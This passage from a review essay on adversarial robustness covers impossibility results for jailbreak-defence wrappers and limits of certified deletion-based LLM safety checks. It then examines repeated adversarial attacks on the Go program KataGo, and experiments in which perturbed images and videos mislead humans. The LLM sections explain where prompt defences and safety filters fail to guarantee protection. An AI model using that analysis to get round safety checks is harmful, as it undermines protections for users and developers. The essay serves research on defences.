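The theorem assumes that each prompt has a score for how unsafe the model's response would be, that this score varies continuously, and that a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold. It also assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't fall into separate pieces.

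In a simple example, the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and prompts scoring below the threshold of 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. A continuous wrapper must then leave 0.5 unchanged too, because its output cannot jump there. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete. Similarly, in the general proof, the set of prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged includes its own edges, while the set of safe prompts does not, so the wrapper leaves at least one prompt on the edge of the safe set unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs with the proof-checking program Lean, so any doubts concern the assumptions and what the conclusion means in practice.

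The failure that the theorem guarantees may be harmless. In the example, a wrapper could leave every number up to 0.5 unchanged and replace each larger number *x* with 1 − *x*. This wrapper is continuous and fails only at exactly 0.5. That failure would be harmless if the developer had set the threshold slightly below the level of real harm.

A further theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe when the score rises very steeply at the edge of safety compared with how fast the wrapper can reduce it. To test this, the researchers arranged prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid according to two features of their wording and simulated several wrappers. One smooth wrapper moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which the score fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three of the 82 grid cells with data would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. This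 agrees with the theorem, but the wrapper did little to make prompts safer. Another wrapper, which could move prompts up to eight cells, left no cell unsafe, but the theorem didn't apply to it because it made sudden jumps.

Continuity is also a poor assumption for text. There is no prompt halfway between "cat" and "car", and if prompts are separate points, the space is not connected. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, where a wrapper that turns both into the safe one has all three properties. They reply that a continuous function can be drawn through any finite set of measured scores, and that the theorem applies to every such function. But the failure it guarantees may then lie between real prompts, at a point no user can type.

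The theorem also has a version for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't need continuity. A complete wrapper turns some unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *v* and leaves *v* unchanged, so the model receives *v* whichever one the user sent. This loses information, but the wrapper is meant to remove the harmful part of a request.

The trilemma does not apply to a defence that may refuse prompts. Such a defence can pass every safe prompt unchanged and replace all others with a fixed refusal, which makes it discontinuous at the threshold. As the researchers say, the theorem also does not cover filters on the model's output or changes to its training. In practice, the harder problem is recognising which prompts are unsafe. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some specially constructed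 models no filter much weaker than the model can reliably tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

### Robustness without a threat model

These theorems specify what the adversary and the defence may do, so readers can check whether they apply to a given system. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) presents a much broader result about artificial general intelligence, the "impossibility of universal robustness". He calls a system robust if, under every permitted change to its tasks, it performs nearly as well as before on all but a share δ of them. According to the theorem, a system isn't robust if some permitted change causes a larger drop in performance on any set of tasks with non-zero probability.

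As stated, the theorem is false unless δ is zero. If δ is 5% and the worst permitted change harms 1% of tasks, the system meets the definition of robustness, which contradicts the theorem. If δ is zero, the theorem is true but nearly trivial, because it means only that a system that sometimes fails doesn't always succeed. It gives no reason to expect that a harmful change exists. Majumdar has better support for his conclusion that a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and the permitted changes, which are both part of a threat model.

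### Certification by random deletion

Robustness can be proved if the threat model is narrow enough. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced a method for images that also works for text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A safety check based on this method keeps *k* of a prompt's *N* tokens at random, blanks out the rest, and uses a classifier to label the result safe or harmful. It repeats this many times with different random choices and takes the majority label.

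Suppose an adversary replaces *r* of the tokens. There are C(*N*, *k*) ways to choose which tokens to keep, where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items from *N*. Of these, C(*N* − *r*, *k*) avoid every replaced token. The probability that the classifier sees no replaced token is therefore

ρ = C(*N* − *r*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

In those cases, it sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack and votes the same way. The adversary can influence only the other 1 − ρ of the votes. At worst, the winning verdict loses a share of 1 − ρ and the runner-up gains the same amount, so the lead shrinks by at most 2(1 − ρ). The verdict can't change if

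lead > 2(1 − ρ)

With 100 tokens and 10 kept, ρ is 0.9 for one replaced token, so the lead must exceed 20 percentage points. For six replaced tokens, ρ is about 0.522 and the lead must exceed 95.5 points. For seven, ρ is about 0.467 and the required lead is over 100 points, which is impossible, so the guarantee can cover at most six replaced tokens. A different proof couldn't raise this limit without assuming more about the classifier, because with seven replaced tokens, a classifier that is fooled whenever it sees one would give the wrong answer in more than half of the votes.

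*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models but states the condition as a lead greater than 1 − 2ρ. This is 1, or 100 percentage points, below the correct threshold of 2(1 − ρ), which is the result of the paper's own proof and of Levine and Feizi's derivation. The mistake matters because a lead can't exceed 100 points, so the correct condition can be met only when ρ is above one half. When only one token is replaced, ρ is the share of tokens deleted, so a check that keeps half the tokens or more can't guarantee anything.

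The table compares the correct limits, which hold for prompts of any length, with the results that Cheng and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B. The last column shows the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when it receives only the kept tokens.

| Tokens kept | Most replaced tokens the guarantee can cover | Median number reported as covered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
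| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 68.3% |

The recommended setting keeps 70% of the tokens, which barely reduces accuracy but provides no guarantee. The defence may still stop many attacks in practice, and in the reported tests it cut the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. This evidence is experimental, however, and an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

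Deletion reduces accuracy less in simple images than in text. Levine and Feizi kept only 45 of the 784 pixels in each handwritten digit and still classified about 97% of digits correctly. For at least half of the test images, the guarantee covered any change to eight pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a digit contain largely the same information, whereas deleting a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A developer could preserve the quality of the answers by using deletion only for the safety check and letting the model answer from the full prompt, but the check would still be based on a small fraction of the request's words.

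Other guarantees for text have different weaknesses. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly alters characters in the prompt. Its guarantee rests on the assumption that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that attacks' success rates fall gradually instead, and replaces the assumption with a curve fitted to known attacks. The new guarantee is more realistic, but it may not hold for an attack that follows a different curve. Random changes can also alter a prompt's meaning and weaken the guarantee. To address this, *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) groups the altered prompts by meaning and filters out the unsuitable ones.

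Guarantees are harder to give for a model's full reply than for a verdict. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with attacks on training data, points out that changing one token of a reply affects the probabilities of all later tokens. A guarantee that the first word will stay the same therefore doesn't ensure that the rest is safe. It is also stricter than safety requires, because two replies can begin with different words and be equally harmless.

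Even a correct deletion guarantee applies only to prompts that differ from a given one in a few tokens. The derivation assumes that the adversary replaces tokens without adding or removing any, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who adds a paragraph or rewrites the whole request. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, allows the adversary to write a prompt of any length.

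## Experiments on superhuman Go programs

Go is a favourable setting for robustness because the minimax theorem guarantees that an unexploitable strategy exists, and an adversary can only make legal moves. Since 2022, researchers have attacked the Go program KataGo several times, and its developer, David Wu, has trained it to resist their attacks. The results show how well great skill and repeated repair protect a learner from exploitation.

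### How Go and KataGo work

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player who holds more of the board wins.

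A cyclic group is one whose stones link up in a ring around some of the opponent's stones. The rules treat it like any other group. If the opponent also surrounds the ring from outside and the ring has no eyes, its owner must capture the stones inside before the opponent fills the ring's liberties. An amateur can see who is ahead in this race by counting the liberties.

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates who will win. The search follows promising moves to new positions, evaluates those positions with the network, and uses the results to update its ratings of the moves that led there. Each position it examines is called a visit. With one visit, KataGo plays the network's first choice and is about as strong as a top-100 European player, while with 4,096 visits it is much stronger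 than any human.

KataGo trains by playing games against itself. Its network learns to predict which moves the search ranked highest and which side won. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and produces better examples for the network to learn from.

### Training an adversary

Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020. They trained adversaries to beat simulated humanoid robots that had learned a two-player contest by self-play. The adversaries could affect what their victims saw only by acting in the same environment. But the robots were below human level, so their weakness might have been due to limited skill, a possibility that could be tested on KataGo.

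Wang and colleagues had their adversary play a frozen copy of KataGo and trained it only on its own moves, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers first set it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or gave KataGo more visits.

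The finished adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary examined only 600 positions per move, and more search did not help it. Human amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such cycles become rarer in real games as skill rises, and they would not have predicted one at this level.

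Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network. People using the attack did better. The Go expert on the team beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The expert also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. In separate work, Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a replica of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. The adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

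### The pass and cyclic attacks

The pass attack exploited the way computer Go is scored. The adversary took one corner and scattered a few stones through the territory KataGo controlled. Human players would usually agree that those stones were lost, but under the rules for computer Go, an area that still contains enemy stones doesn't count as territory. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. KataGo had trained under these rules, so passing was a real mistake, but a shallow one, since the attack worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. A rule against early passing stopped the attack.

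The cyclic attack exploits KataGo's misjudgement of the position itself. The adversary places a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the inside group, which has few liberties, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before it loses the ring.

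### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from hand-written positions that contained threatened rings. He later added more as online players found new versions, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary. But after the adversary trained for about 1,150 more chip-days, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

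Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked two later networks. A new cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Wu added positions from this attack to the training games, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then trained another adversary, which made a larger, oblong ring and beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

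They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one in return. But the adversary has arranged the game so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which Go forbids. A group that KataGo had evaluated as dead then survives. The gift attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although KataGo is already superhuman at 64. It was much less successful beyond about 1,000 visits. After Wu added gift positions to the training games, the same adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. This doesn't show that the new network can resist every gift attack, because the adversary had not trained against it.

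The third cyclic adversary was no harder to produce than the second. It took 293 chip-days of further training, starting from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, while the second, which beat the December 2023 network, took 1,098. The comparison is rough because the training schedules differed, but an attacker who keeps old attacks only needs to adapt them, and a year of extra defensive training had not made that require much compute.

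### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer trained it on few hostile positions because he wanted to keep it strong in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues prioritized robustness. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program. The program played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

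In every round, the program quickly learned to beat that round's adversary, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the last adversary, which the program never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary took 26% as much computing as developing the program had, including KataGo's original training and the eight earlier adversaries.

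A win rate alone doesn't prove that an opponent has found a blind spot. The ordinary 2022 version of KataGo won 66% of games against the hardened program when both had 4,096 visits, because the extra training had slightly weakened the hardened program's normal play. The last adversary's wins are different because it follows a poor strategy built around one trick, and the position it aims for is easy for a person to handle. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently rescue it by taking over at well-chosen moments, and none of the programs they tested met this standard.

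A real attacker might not have access to a program's intermediate versions, so the researchers also trained two adversaries against the final version alone. One started from an early stage of the original adversary, before it had learned to use rings. It independently learned a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The researchers named it after *atari*, the Go term for a group with a single liberty left, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. It then threatens to cut the program's ring in two. The program could capture some of the exposed stones, but instead it fills its own last liberty to keep the ring connected, and loses the whole ring. The other adversary passes for its first few moves and then makes a ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

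Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find new attacks took 5,114 chip-days, about 18 times the 282 it took to train the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a program might become fully robust if someone found a way to generate varied attacks with much less computing.

The successful attacks also help answer whether retraining creates new weaknesses or uncovers old ones, which earlier results left open. The last adversary beat all nine hardened versions of the program, not only the final one. The adversary with the oblong ring had trained against the May 2024 network, but it won 35% of games at 65,536 visits against the December 2023 network, more than the adversary built for that network. Wu found that older networks also misjudged the gift positions. Most of these weaknesses therefore existed before the repairs that failed to remove them. Such weaknesses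 could in principle run out, but nothing in nine rounds suggests that they were about to.

### A different network design

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. A ring can stretch across much of the board, so a network that works locally might fail to recognise it. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

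The new design did not remove the weakness. Wang's original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without having trained against it. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Wang's Go expert, who also worked on this study, beat the program at the same setting and found it the easiest of the hardened programs to defeat.

### What search buys

KataGo uses search to check its network's initial evaluations, and with unlimited visits it would eventually find the best move. The table shows how much protection search gives at practical numbers of visits. The last column gives the total compute used to train each attack, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the compute used to train the program it beat. All the compute figures follow Tseng and colleagues, whose estimate for KataGo is higher than Wang and colleagues', so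 the original attack appears as 10% instead of 14%.

| Program attacked | Attack | Win rate, by the program's visits per move | Attack's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original cyclic | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | second cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | oblong cyclic | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
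| After nine rounds | last adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | "atari" cyclic | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic with early passes | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

(The last figure is so high because the transformer had little training. The attack on it needed 409 new chip-days, about 73% of what the program itself took.)

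More search always helped KataGo, but by very different amounts. An eightfold increase almost stopped the "atari" attack. Against the original attack, about 2,400 times as many visits reduced the adversary's win rate by only 25 percentage points. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on expensive home equipment, which is impractical in a normal game. The result at that level is uncertain because it comes from only 50 games.

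How much search helps against an attack seems to depend on how far ahead the loss lies. In the gift attack, the loss comes a small, fixed number of moves after KataGo's mistake, so a deeper search finds the trap. The Go expert could reproduce this attack against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512 visits. In a cyclic attack, the adversary can delay the capture for a long time while the ring looks safe. The search spends most of its visits on moves the network already rates highly, so when the network has high confidence that the ring is safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that would save the ring.

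Search can also correct the network when the fight is small enough. On an 11-by-11 board, the researchers set up a ring that the vision transformer misjudged. With 512 visits, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning in a position that Black was winning. With 2,048 visits, its estimate fell to 6.5%.

Three of the adversaries won 55% to 91% of games against programs using 512 visits when they used only 64 visits themselves, and 13% to 29% when they used no search. The adversaries were therefore not winning just by searching more than their victims.

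### Why the programs misjudge rings

In the same 11-by-11 position, the failure depended on the ring being closed. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the transformer correctly gave White a 1.7% chance of winning at 512 visits. Wang and colleagues had found something similar inside KataGo when they compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The network processed them similarly until its 26th layer, where a few channels reacted very differently. Training against the attack changed those channels.

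Wu suggested that a convolutional network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. For example, such a method might pass information from stone to stone along a group. This would work on a chain with two ends, but on a ring the information might return to its starting point and be counted twice. The transformer's failure rules out convolution as the only cause, though convolution may still contribute. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would do better.

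Some evidence suggests that network design does affect vulnerability. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the attack's chance of success was 23.9% against this network, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. This measures resistance to a known attack, which KataGo's history shows is weak evidence of resistance to a new one.

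Tseng and colleagues put more blame on self-play, in which the opponent shares the program's errors. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, and no game exposes the mistake. Proofs that self-play reaches an unexploitable strategy don't rule this out, because they apply to idealised versions that actual training only approximates.

But self-play can't be the whole explanation either. For 19-by-19 Go, Ju and colleagues trained both their networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional network was still vulnerable in most of the test. If strong players seldom let a ring come under threat, networks may learn little about rings from human games, just as they do from self-play. The common factor would then be a lack of variety in the training games.

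After nine rounds, the hardened program had met rings in a large number of games and still lost to rings of a slightly different shape, so variety doesn't explain the failure. A person needs only one explanation to learn a procedure that covers every case, roughly "count the liberties and capture the inside group in time". The program seems to have learned many separate patterns instead.

In comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu pointed out that the "atari" attack and the attack on the transformer were still attacks on cyclic groups, and that such positions vary combinatorially. Rings differ in size, location, the shape of the stones inside, the number of liberties and the way the stones connect. If there were ten such features with four possibilities each, there would be more than a million kinds of ring. Training on examples can cover only a small fraction of them, so a learner that doesn't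 grasp the general rule will always leave some uncovered. The failure therefore looks more like one missing idea that an adversary can exploit in many ways than an endless supply of unrelated defects.

That diagnosis suggests several remedies, though nobody has shown that they work at KataGo's level. Developers could train a program against a population of different opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft, or use methods that aim directly at an unexploitable strategy, which have scaled to the board game Stratego. A program could also keep learning while under attack. The adversaries had thousands of games against an opponent that never changed, and few human players would play that many without adapting.

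### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed a good deal since. The KataGo release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list experimental support for training transformers, but no change aimed at rings. *Transformers are here*, a later notice from the online analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo's new transformer network gives much stronger analysis at about the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often, but it gives no figures for attacks. The results for the mixed network suggest that the new design might be safer, though those for the earlier vision transformer are a reason not to assume that it is safe. Finding out would require training an adversary against the new network itself.

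In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start and without a cyclic attack. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a deciding game without fierce fighting, in which Shin protected his early lead and won by 11.5 points. KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours. Shin needed two extra stones to win a normal game, whereas the expert on Wang's team won after giving KataGo nine. The opponents and conditions differed, but the contrast gives an idea of how much the blind spot helped.

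### From Go programs to general learners

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder elsewhere. Go has fixed rules and gives an attacker few ways to interfere. Its programs are far better than people, and making them more robust need not, in principle, sacrifice anything. Most practical tasks lack at least one of these advantages. This is a strong argument against expecting skill alone to bring robustness, since KataGo was exploitable despite being superhuman.

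These experiments are weaker evidence that blind spots are unavoidable. A program that played Go perfectly would have none, and programs may be close to perfect on very small boards. Wu considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, though without a rigorous proof. None of the adversaries' characteristic tricks won games on boards smaller than 11 by 11, although the adversaries had little practice on those sizes and might have found something with more. Even 9-by-9 Go isn't settled. Wu's *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the lines considered drawn had stayed that way since the 2024 version, but the evaluations of some other variations had changed widely. On the full board, and in most tasks outside games, no learner is close to being free of mistakes.

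The searches found few families of attack, but they may have missed others. Apart from the pass and gift attacks, every reliable attack on these programs used a ring, which would be encouraging if a single insight could remove them all. But most of the adversaries started from one that already used rings, which probably made them more likely to find ring attacks. The researchers deliberately started two adversaries from an earlier stage, and one found the gift attack while the other returned to rings. Two searches are too few to show how many families there are.

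A more general learner than KataGo might handle rings better. KataGo learns only from positions and results, so nobody can explain to it what a ring is, but human novices can learn the defence from a short explanation. A learner that could take such advice and apply it to every ring would avoid the failure that persisted through nine rounds of training, though its extra abilities would give attackers other weaknesses to exploit.

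## Experiments on human perception

People are the best-known general learners. They can learn a rule from one explanation, which KataGo cannot do, and apply it in new situations. They also make perceptual mistakes, some so reliably that anyone can induce them with a pencil and paper. The competent judge who reveals a blind spot in human perception can be someone with a ruler or stopwatch, or the same person with more time to look.

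### Illusions as a cost of good inference

The light that reaches the eye never fully determines what is out there, so the brain has to rely partly on expectations. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) proposed that several motion illusions result from using expectations well. They assumed that the eye's measurements of motion are noisy and that slow movement is more common than fast movement. Their model combines the measurements with this expectation by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior (how probable each velocity was before looking) by the likelihood (how well each velocity fits the measurement).

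In a simple case, objects move left or right along a line. Their velocities follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 cm per second. The eye's measurement *m* has a random error with a standard deviation of *s*. Multiplying the two curves gives a third, whose peak is the best estimate:

estimate = *m* × 10² / (10² + *s*²)

If *s* is 5, an object moving at 10 cm per second appears on average to move at 8. In the model, halving the contrast between an object and its background doubles the effective noise, which raises *s* to 10. The same object then appears on average to move at only 5 cm per second, even though the calculation contains no error.

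No rule has a lower average squared error for these objects than the Bayesian rule. At low contrast, its average squared error is 50, compared with 100 for using each measurement as the estimate. But for an object with velocity *v*, the Bayesian rule's error is 25 + *v*²/4, which is more than 100 if the object moves faster than about 17 cm per second. Only about 8% of objects are that fast, so the rule does well on average. An adversary who could choose the speed would choose a high one. At 30 cm per second, the Bayesian rule's error is 250, two and a half times the error from using the measurement alone.

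The effect of contrast on apparent speed may explain why drivers tend to speed up in fog. The model also accounts for an illusion in which a thin rhombus moving horizontally seems to move diagonally when its contrast is low. A straight edge reveals only the part of its motion at right angles to itself. The sides of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they leave a wide range of velocities possible, and the slowest of these, which the prior favors, are diagonal. At high contrast, or with a fatter rhombus, the measurements are precise enough to outweigh the prior. Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of low-contrast rhombuses from thin to fat, and the model closely matched the gradual change in the direction they reported.

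They had no direct evidence that people expect slow motion, and they adjusted the model's one free parameter by hand for each experiment. The basic model was also a poor fit to the exact way apparent speed depends on contrast. People may instead have learned how speed and contrast go together in natural scenes. Either way, the illusion would come from a rule that works well in ordinary conditions. Other illusions are harder to explain. Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions* that no single explanation is generally accepted for Rotating Snakes, a still picture whose coloured discs seem to turn.

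### Adversarial images shown to people

Most illusions use specially drawn figures. Experiments with adversarial images test whether a small change to an ordinary photograph can also mislead people. The concentration theorems give some reason to expect that it can, since they apply to any classifier that makes mistakes, human or artificial, if images have the required geometry. But nobody can calculate an attack on a brain the way they can for a network.

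An attack on one network often works on another, and Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues relied on this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They added a layer to each of ten networks that blurs an image roughly as the eye does, then designed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Each of 38 people saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which was visible, but people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object.

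As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its match with the picture. Some participants did the test with more than one pair of classes, which gave 91 sets of results. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the perturbation the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, estimate that people's error rate is 4 to 9 percentage points higher in a test of this design.

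The perturbation might have caused the extra errors only by hiding useful details. Elsayed's team therefore also asked people to choose between two classes when neither was right. For example, people had to say whether a picture of an aeroplane, altered to make the networks more likely to classify it as a dog, showed a cat or a dog. The perturbation in these pictures could be up to 40 levels. People chose the targeted class more than half the time, so the perturbation carried some information about that class. The bias was statistically significant only among their quicker answers.

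Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used perturbations of 2 to 16 levels. In three experiments, each with about 390 people, participants compared two altered versions of one photograph. In one experiment, they might see two versions of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards another class, and be asked which looked more like a cat. With a change of only 2 levels, they chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, the human bias was about 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the experiment.

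This is good evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle patterns, but not that the alterations fooled anyone. Participants knew they were looking at an omelette, and when asked to name the object in a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. Each experiment also had its own weakness. In one, people might have picked the sharper image, and in another the more distorted one, although a further test counted against the distortion explanation. The cat question rules out a fixed preference for one image, because people changed their choice when asked about the other class, but it is an odd question that people may interpret differently.

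Images made with robust networks had much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested 119 people online, showing each image for 200 milliseconds and offering nine kinds of animal as answers. They limited the Euclidean length of the change to 30, while two ordinary photographs of the same size are typically about 130 apart. A change of 30 spread evenly over the image would alter each pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255.

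Neither random noise of this size nor perturbations made with an ordinary network had much effect on recognition. When the perturbations were made with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The method worked nearly as well on arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short viewing times alone don't explain the result.

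### Mistakes and changed pictures

Gaziv's participants may not have been wrong. If altering a picture of a dog makes it show a recognisable cat, someone who answers "cat" is describing it correctly. Adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, so an attack on it has to use features that people recognise. The longer viewing times strengthen this objection, since true mistakes should become rarer as people look longer. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study of human accuracy, some of the attacked images had likewise become pictures of something else.

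The objection is weaker against Elsayed's experiment, because unhurried viewers still saw the original object, though Guan and Valiant (2019) complain in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech* that some of its images look like blends of two classes. Hidden detail may also account for part of the effect. In the cat and dog test run by Veerabadran's team, people given unlimited time still made errors on 13.5% of the altered images, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

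Forced choices can also exaggerate agreement between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often guess what label a network will give an adversarial image, even when the image looks like television static. Guessing the label correctly doesn't show that the image fools people too. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of the agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. Agreement fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and the answers offered.

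Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tested monkeys and people on similar images. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces, with a typical change of up to 28 levels per pixel value. They then showed each image to two macaques for 100 milliseconds while recording from face-selective neurons. With the largest changes, the best method shifted the neurons' responses enough for 21% of the altered faces to register as monkey faces.

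People had at least a second to look at each face before classifying it as human or monkey. They answered "monkey" for 64% of the faces altered by the most successful method, which used a model of 22 neurons from one of the monkeys. Blurring and other untargeted changes of the same size succeeded at most 14% of the time. Attacks designed for ordinary networks barely worked on people or monkeys.

Another of Yuan's tests shows the confound most clearly. The researchers started with random noise and faded in a photograph of a human face, and people reported a face 94% of the time. They were right, because the picture did contain a face. The altered human faces are harder to judge, because there is no independent standard for when a human face has become a monkey's. This may not matter to an attacker who cares only about how the picture looks to someone. But an attacker who can visibly change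 a photograph can often replace it altogether, so such images give little advantage.

### Misheard speech

Guan and Valiant tested people on recorded speech, where experimenters know what the speaker said. They used the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips form one sound changes how people hear another. They replaced the video and left the sound unchanged. From 200 common words drawn at random from novels, they picked 147 that seemed vulnerable to the effect and tested them on 20 people. Listeners misidentified 10.0% of the words when they heard only the sound and 24.8% when they also saw the misleading video.

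The effect persisted in whole sentences, where context might have corrected it. In an online test with more than 1,000 people, the error rate rose from 13.4% with the original videos to 32.8% with the misleading ones. One listener heard "Of course that settled it" as "Of course Max settled it". Guan and Valiant chose the 32 test sentences from a random sample of 300 because they expected them to mislead listeners, so the rate for ordinary speech would be lower.

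These are real mistakes about what someone said, but people were not always confident in them. Even those who understood a sentence correctly reported an average uncertainty of 42.9% with the misleading video, compared with 19.4% with the original. Guan and Valiant also point out that their videos are not strict adversarial examples, because a voice paired with the wrong lips is far from anything people normally encounter. Using lip movements is usually sensible because they help people follow speech in a noisy room, but as with slow motion, an adversary can exploit a habit that improves average performance.

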